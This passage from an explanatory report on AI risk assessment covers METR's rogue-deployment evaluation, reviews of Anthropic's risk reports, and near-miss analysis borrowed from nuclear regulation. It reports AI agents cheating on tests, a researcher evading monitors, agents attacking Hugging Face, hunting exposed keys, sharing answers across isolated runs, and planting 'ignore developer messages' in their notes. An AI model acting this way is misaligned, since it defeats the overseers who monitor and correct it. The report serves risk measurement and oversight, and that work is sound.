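METR's assessment, published in May 2026, evaluated companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and it covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). Each also shared private information about the models' capabilities and how it used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when companies release models. That schedule suits the risk METR was studying, because an agent can do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it.

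The harm METR considered was a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity (the chance of getting past the safeguards). URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary that may contain errors, lists some of the evidence:

- METR estimated that the agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than two days, which was about as much as its test could measure.
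- In 16% of their successes on hard tasks, the agents had cheated.
- METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment.

The task length is evidence about means. Cheating and past incidents are evidence about motive, but fairly indirect. An agent that cheats to pass a test has shown that it will break rules to finish a task, but not that it has a motive to run without permission.

To estimate opportunity, METR could draw on the work of the researcher who had spent weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring in place of a model. According to METR (2026), the researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The success rate depends heavily on who makes the attempt, because a person can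 plan in private, while a model often has to plan in text that a monitor can read. The researcher's success rate would be a better guide for a model that could plan without writing anything down.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. In a fault tree, the three conditions would sit under an AND gate because all of them are required, so the lack of means is enough to block a highly robust deployment. That part of the conclusion holds only while the agents lack the means, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

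This does not contradict Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same period. METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, which might be small and do little damage, whereas Anthropic asked how likely its models were to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's "plausibly" also describes a possibility rather than a rate, so it can't be multiplied by a number of opportunities.

METR acknowledged several limits of the exercise. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR noted this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims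 that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and it stands by its conclusions. Even so, a company that withdraws without public notice can bias the published evidence. Suppose five companies begin such an exercise and the one with the worst results withdraws. The published findings would be accurate for the remaining four but too favourable as a description of all five.

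### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's October 2025 pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but found several subclaims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR reviewed the new version.

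METR was more critical of the February section on automated R&D, the threat that AI systems could speed up research in dangerous ways. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating R&D in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low.

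Two further reviews covered the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but they can't check the evidence behind those claims. They couldn't discover, for example, that a test had been easier for a model to recognise than the report suggested.

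METR had much more access for its review of the August section on automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold would be of little use if models could cross it only once the overall risk was high. A developer that treats a low overall rating as proof that its models have not crossed the threshold would therefore lose the warning.

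METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it used, but they can't repeat the reasoning.

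METR has usually accepted Anthropic's rating while disputing some of the reasons for it. This is more reassuring about the current models than about the next ones. METR could accept a rating because of evidence that the written argument leaves out, such as weeks of public use without a serious incident. But a developer deciding whether to start using a new model internally has no such record, so it has to rely on the argument METR found weak. Agreement is also easier when everyone thinks the risk is low. Nobody has yet seen how these reviews would work if an assessor found a high risk in a model that its developer badly wanted to use.

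### Words or numbers

Verbal ratings have advantages when there is little data. Carlsmith's 5% looks precise, but other guesses for his premises gave anything from about 1% to about 40%. A rating of "low" is less likely to give a false impression of precision. It also directs attention to the argument, where METR's reviewers found most to dispute. And if two assessors agree that a risk is low but neither could defend a particular number, "low" describes their agreement better than a compromise figure would.

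Verbal ratings are hard to combine. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of three low probabilities could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand, and no rule determines which word describes it. Several risks that an assessor would call "very low" can also add up to one that deserves a higher rating, since eight independent pathways that each have a 1% chance of causing the harm have almost an 8% chance together. Anthropic rates both individual pathways and the total, and a reader needs at least rough numbers to check that these ratings are consistent.

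A rating in words can also leave it unclear whether it describes probability or expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. Someone might call this risk very low based on its probability, but probably would not based on its expected harm. Several of Anthropic's August claims concern expected harm and others concern probability, and Anthropic rates both with the same few words.

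Numbers make such problems visible and disagreements easier to find. The intelligence officials who all accepted "serious possibility" in 1951 did not discover that they disagreed until someone asked them for odds. Numbers also let readers replace one input and see how the total changes. The figures in the covert capabilities example were invented, but they still showed that the shared assumption mattered more than any other term, which would be hard to see from words alone.

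A sensible compromise is to define each word by a numerical range and give the number where one exists. Before its tests, the coding agent's company could define a chance of at least one harmful event a year as "low" below 10%, "moderate" from 10% to 50%, and "high" above 50%. With the original tools, the Jeffreys prior gives 13% and the uniform prior gives 25%, so the company can report "moderate" without settling which prior is better. With the improved tools, the Jeffreys prior gives 35%, which is "moderate", but the uniform prior gives 57%, which is "high". The company would then have to report both words or defend its choice of prior.

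It would also have to keep the numbers to make its decision. Its 20% limit for deployment falls inside the "moderate" range, so a manager who knew only that the risk was "moderate" could not tell whether to deploy the agent.

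## Checking an estimate against experience and using it in a decision

Once the coding agent is in use, the company can compare its estimate with what happens. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that one risk-management standard stresses this comparison, and that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to monitor their models after release. The comparison is difficult for a rare harm because the company will usually observe no cases of it.

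### What a quiet quarter shows

Suppose the company expects an agent to cause one harmful event a year and would notice half of all such events. In a quarter it should expect to notice 1 × ¼ × ½ = 0.125 events, so the chance of noticing none is e^(−0.125), or 0.88. For an agent that never causes the harm, that chance is 1. If the company had thought these two agents equally likely, a quarter with no noticed events would lower the probability of the harmful one only from 50% to 47%.

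The result depends on the detection rate, which is the share of events the company would notice:

| Detection rate | Chance of a quiet quarter | Chance of a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 80% | 41% |
| 100% | 78% | 37% |

Even with perfect detection, three months with no detected events is little evidence for or against a rate of one event a year. It is stronger evidence against much higher rates. If the agent caused 20 events a year and the company noticed half, the company would notice none in only 8% of quarters.

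The company can measure its detection rate by staging harmless unauthorised changes and counting how many its monitors and engineers report. If they report 20 of 40, the 95% range for the detection rate is about 34% to 66%. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that such monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

Some events leave few traces inside the company. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Outsiders know even less, since they usually hear only of events that a company both notices and publishes. If events happen once a year on average, and the company notices half of them and publishes half of those, there is a 94% chance that it will publish none in a given quarter.

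These figures assume that the agent causes harm at a steady rate. An agent that waits until it has wider permissions, or until nobody reviews its work, will almost certainly produce a quiet quarter. If the company thought there was a 10% probability that its agent was waiting in this way, a quiet quarter would leave that figure unchanged or raise it very slightly, because a quiet quarter is evidence against steady misbehavior but not against waiting. The company would learn more by repeating its tests each time it widens the agent's permissions.

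### Weeks of public use as evidence

In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

This is fairly good evidence about the model's capabilities. One of METR's main objections was that Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, and had mostly relied on a survey of 16 employees. Many users push a new model hard and publicise what it can do, so a dramatic new ability would probably have come to light.

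The same weeks are much weaker evidence about sabotage. If a problem caused a visible incident once a week on average, only about 2% of months would pass without one, but if it caused one every ten years, 99% of months would. Some sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data, would also happen inside Anthropic and could take longer than a few weeks to show. METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, even a perfect monitor would have a 12% chance of missing all of 20 separate incidents.

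METR also criticised Anthropic for not giving even a rough frequency of misaligned behaviour that would be incompatible with its claims. Without such a figure, almost any record is compatible with the original rating. The coding agent's company can avoid this by writing down, before release, which results would make it raise its estimate and by how much.

### Near misses

Failed attempts are more common than successful ones, so they test an estimate sooner. Nuclear regulators have used this idea for decades. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues recommended using the methods of the Reactor Safety Study to analyse precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident.

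The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. Power plants report notable events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of them. Analysts put the rest into a model of the plant's risk, treating whatever failed as failed and giving everything else its usual chance of failing. If the event could start an accident, as a loss of outside power can, they calculate the probability that damage to the reactor core would follow. If a part was only out of order, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, it is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

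The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, nine from 165 reports and one from an inspection finding. In one of the ten, a Texas reactor lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its backup generators and pumps started. The chance of core damage was about 4 in a million. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period of the programme. But two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk, which a simple count of near misses would not show.

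Through the programme, the NRC also uses real events to test and correct the risk models. These events can reveal shared causes of failure, or ways for operators to recover, that a model left out. The NRC also checks for trends, and for 2015 to 2024 it found no significant increase in any group of precursors and no new ways for components to fail.

The coding agent's company can do the same. It should expect 5,000 opportunities in a quarter. Suppose it can notice half of all attempts, including failed ones. The table shows how the first quarter would change its estimate for the following year, with the original tools, a 5% success probability and a uniform prior:

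| What the company notices in the first quarter | Expected events in the next year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before release | 0.33 | 25% |
| No harmful events (failed attempts not monitored) | 0.32 | 24% |
| No attempts | 0.18 | 15% |
| Two failed attempts | 0.55 | 39% |

A quarter without harmful events provides only about as much evidence as 125 extra tests, because most attempts fail and the company would miss half of those that succeed. If the company notices no attempts at all, including failed ones, the quarter provides as much evidence as 2,500 tests. Monitoring failed attempts can therefore move the company's risk estimate below its 20% limit, or well above it, within three months.

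The company can also score each near miss as the NRC does. An attempt that the live system blocks gets a score of 5%, its usual chance of causing the harm. If the system carries out the change and an engineer reverses it within an hour, the score is 25%, because only the engineers could then prevent the harm. A fault in the safeguards gets a score even if no attempt happens. If the alerts fail for two weeks and nobody can reverse a change in that time, the success probability is 20% instead of 5%, which adds about 0.04 expected events.

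These scores are useful for deciding which near misses to investigate, but adding them up overstates the risk. A fifth of attempts get past the live system and score 25%, while the rest score 5%. The average score is therefore 9%, but only 5% of attempts cause the harm. Changes in the total over time are still informative if the bias stays the same.

A long absence of near misses can be a warning too. If the company expected to notice five attempts in a year, the chance of noticing none would be only 0.7%. It should check whether its monitors are working before it lowers the estimate.

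### What the 2026 disclosures make possible

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's decades of reports, but they have begun to publish reports of incidents. OpenAI set out a procedure in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the steps in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer. Security or legal duties can delay the details, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

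The first six reports are useful for finding missing pathways. In one, a model searched public code on GitHub for exposed keys. The coding agent's fault tree covers only keys in the company's own files and credential stores, so the company should consider adding public code as a third source. In another report, models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be isolated. An estimate that treats separate runs as independent would leave out this pathway.

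The reports are less useful for estimating rates. OpenAI found 27 context summaries (notes a model writes to itself when a task gets long) where a model had added instructions such as "ignore developer messages". To turn that count into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many summaries OpenAI searched and how many cases the search would miss. A rise in reports can also come from better detection. If a company starts noticing 50% of incidents instead of 10%, its count will rise fivefold with no change in its models.

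Disclosure is voluntary for many near misses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The EU Code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode does not clearly fit either category. This is a serious gap for anyone testing an estimate, because a near miss by definition stops short of serious harm.

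According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law on frontier AI leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The state still has to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives.

### Where another test or safeguard is worth its cost

A sensitivity analysis changes one input or assumption at a time and records how far the answer moves. For the coding agent with its original tools, the starting point is 0.33 expected events a year:

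| Input or assumption | Range | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 15,700 to 24,300 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Success probability | 2.4% to 9% | 0.16 to 0.60 |
| Tools | original or improved | 0.33 to 1.3 |
| Attempt rate | 0.0008% to 0.12% | 0.008 to 1.2 |
| Where attempts happen | evenly spread, or only at poorly guarded systems | 0.33 to 2.7 |

The last row has the highest figure, although it concerns an assumption that is not one of the numbers in the simple multiplication. An analysis that varied only the three measured inputs would leave this assumption untested.

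The table helps the company choose what to measure next, but it does not show which safeguard to buy. Because the factors multiply, halving the number of opportunities reduces the risk as much as halving the attempt rate, even though the company knows the number of opportunities far more precisely. If the company could halve the opportunities by spending $20,000 to delete old keys from the logs, or halve the attempt rate by spending $500,000 to retrain the agent, it should delete the keys first.

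Another test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. At $1 million per harmful event, the expected loss is $333,000 a year, so a $300,000 safeguard that prevents every event is worth buying. If the company first runs another 3,000 propensity tests, the uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the agent makes no attempts in them. In that case, the expected loss falls to $167,000, and the company can skip the safeguard and save $133,000. If the agent makes any attempts, the company buys the safeguard as planned. The tests are therefore worth 50% × $133,000, or about $67,000, which is $22 per test.

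By the same method, even a perfect count of opportunities would be worth only about $3,600, because it would rarely change the decision.

### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

The EU Code has providers consider a model's propensities, capabilities and affordances, but gives them considerable freedom in how they express the resulting risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, providers can use a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". They add that providers lack specific guidance on how to present an estimate so that it is useful for decisions and still shows the uncertainty.

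The Code also requires providers to include a safety margin when they compare a risk with their limit. The margin has to allow for changes after the assessment (such as improved capabilities), weaknesses in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), and safeguards that someone might get around or switch off. The coding agent's fourfold elicitation gap is a reason for such a margin. With the improved tools and the uniform prior, the company would have to cut the success probability from 20% to 3.75% to meet its 20% limit without running more tests.

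Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often leave out this margin and mostly use thresholds based on what a model can do. These capability thresholds are easier to test but cover only one part of deployment risk. A highly capable agent with no access to live systems may be safer than a weaker one that can change all of them. Company frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately, without criteria for the total. If five independent harms each had a 19% chance of occurring, all five would pass a 20% limit, but the chance of at least one occurring would be 65%.

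OpenAI's current rules come from several documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework separates the analysis of a risk from the decision to accept it, and has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

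Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk in terms of a single incident that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. This sets a level of severity, but a threshold for deployment risk also needs a probability and a period. According to Blockport, OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether to update its model reports, and must update them if a model's capabilities change materially or a new integration raises the risk. A new integration can create opportunities even if the model hasn't changed.

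### Judging someone else's estimate

In its review of Opus 4.6, METR rated three things separately: whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. A reader can judge other estimates the same way, with these questions:

1. What exactly counts as the harm, and over what period or number of uses?
2. Do the attempt rate, the opportunities and the success probability describe the same model in the same situations?
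3. Is each number an average or an upper bound?
4. If the tests found no attempts, how many independent tests were there, and how many did the model recognise?
5. Were success rates still rising when the testers stopped improving their methods?
6. Could one cause raise several factors at once, or disable several safeguards?
7. Who searched for missing pathways, and did a second team search independently?
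8. If the true risk were ten times higher, what would the developer have noticed by now?

The last question often reveals the most. If the honest answer is "nothing", a good record so far adds little to the estimate.

### Open evidence and the case for redaction

A reader can answer these questions only if the developer or evaluator publishes enough evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify, so much more concrete evidence is the most urgent need. Outside investigators should publish as much of this evidence as they can. Readers may have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

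Cotra gives three reasons. Competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Outside scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe but benefit less than company employees do from faster progress, so they may weigh speed against safety differently. Published evidence also shows which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

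There are good reasons to withhold some details. A description of a weak safeguard can help an attacker. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns developers of serious flaws before telling the public when this is likely to reduce harm. Published test scenarios can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen them can no longer be tested fairly on them. Cotra accepts that investigators have limited time and must protect companies' intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, on which Cotra worked, described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

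An evaluator can check redactions, as METR did in its review of Opus 4.6. METR saw the full text and considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they were reasonably balanced against the public's interest, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It accepted all five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. This kind of check reassures readers that a company has not hidden an obvious problem, but they still can't reproduce the reasoning themselves.

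Much of the information readers need to calculate the risk is not sensitive. The coding agent's company could publish its count of 20,000 opportunities, 3,000 tests without an attempt, 10 successes in 200 trials, and its detection rate, while withholding the names of its poorly guarded systems. Readers could then redo the calculation with a different prior without learning where to attack.
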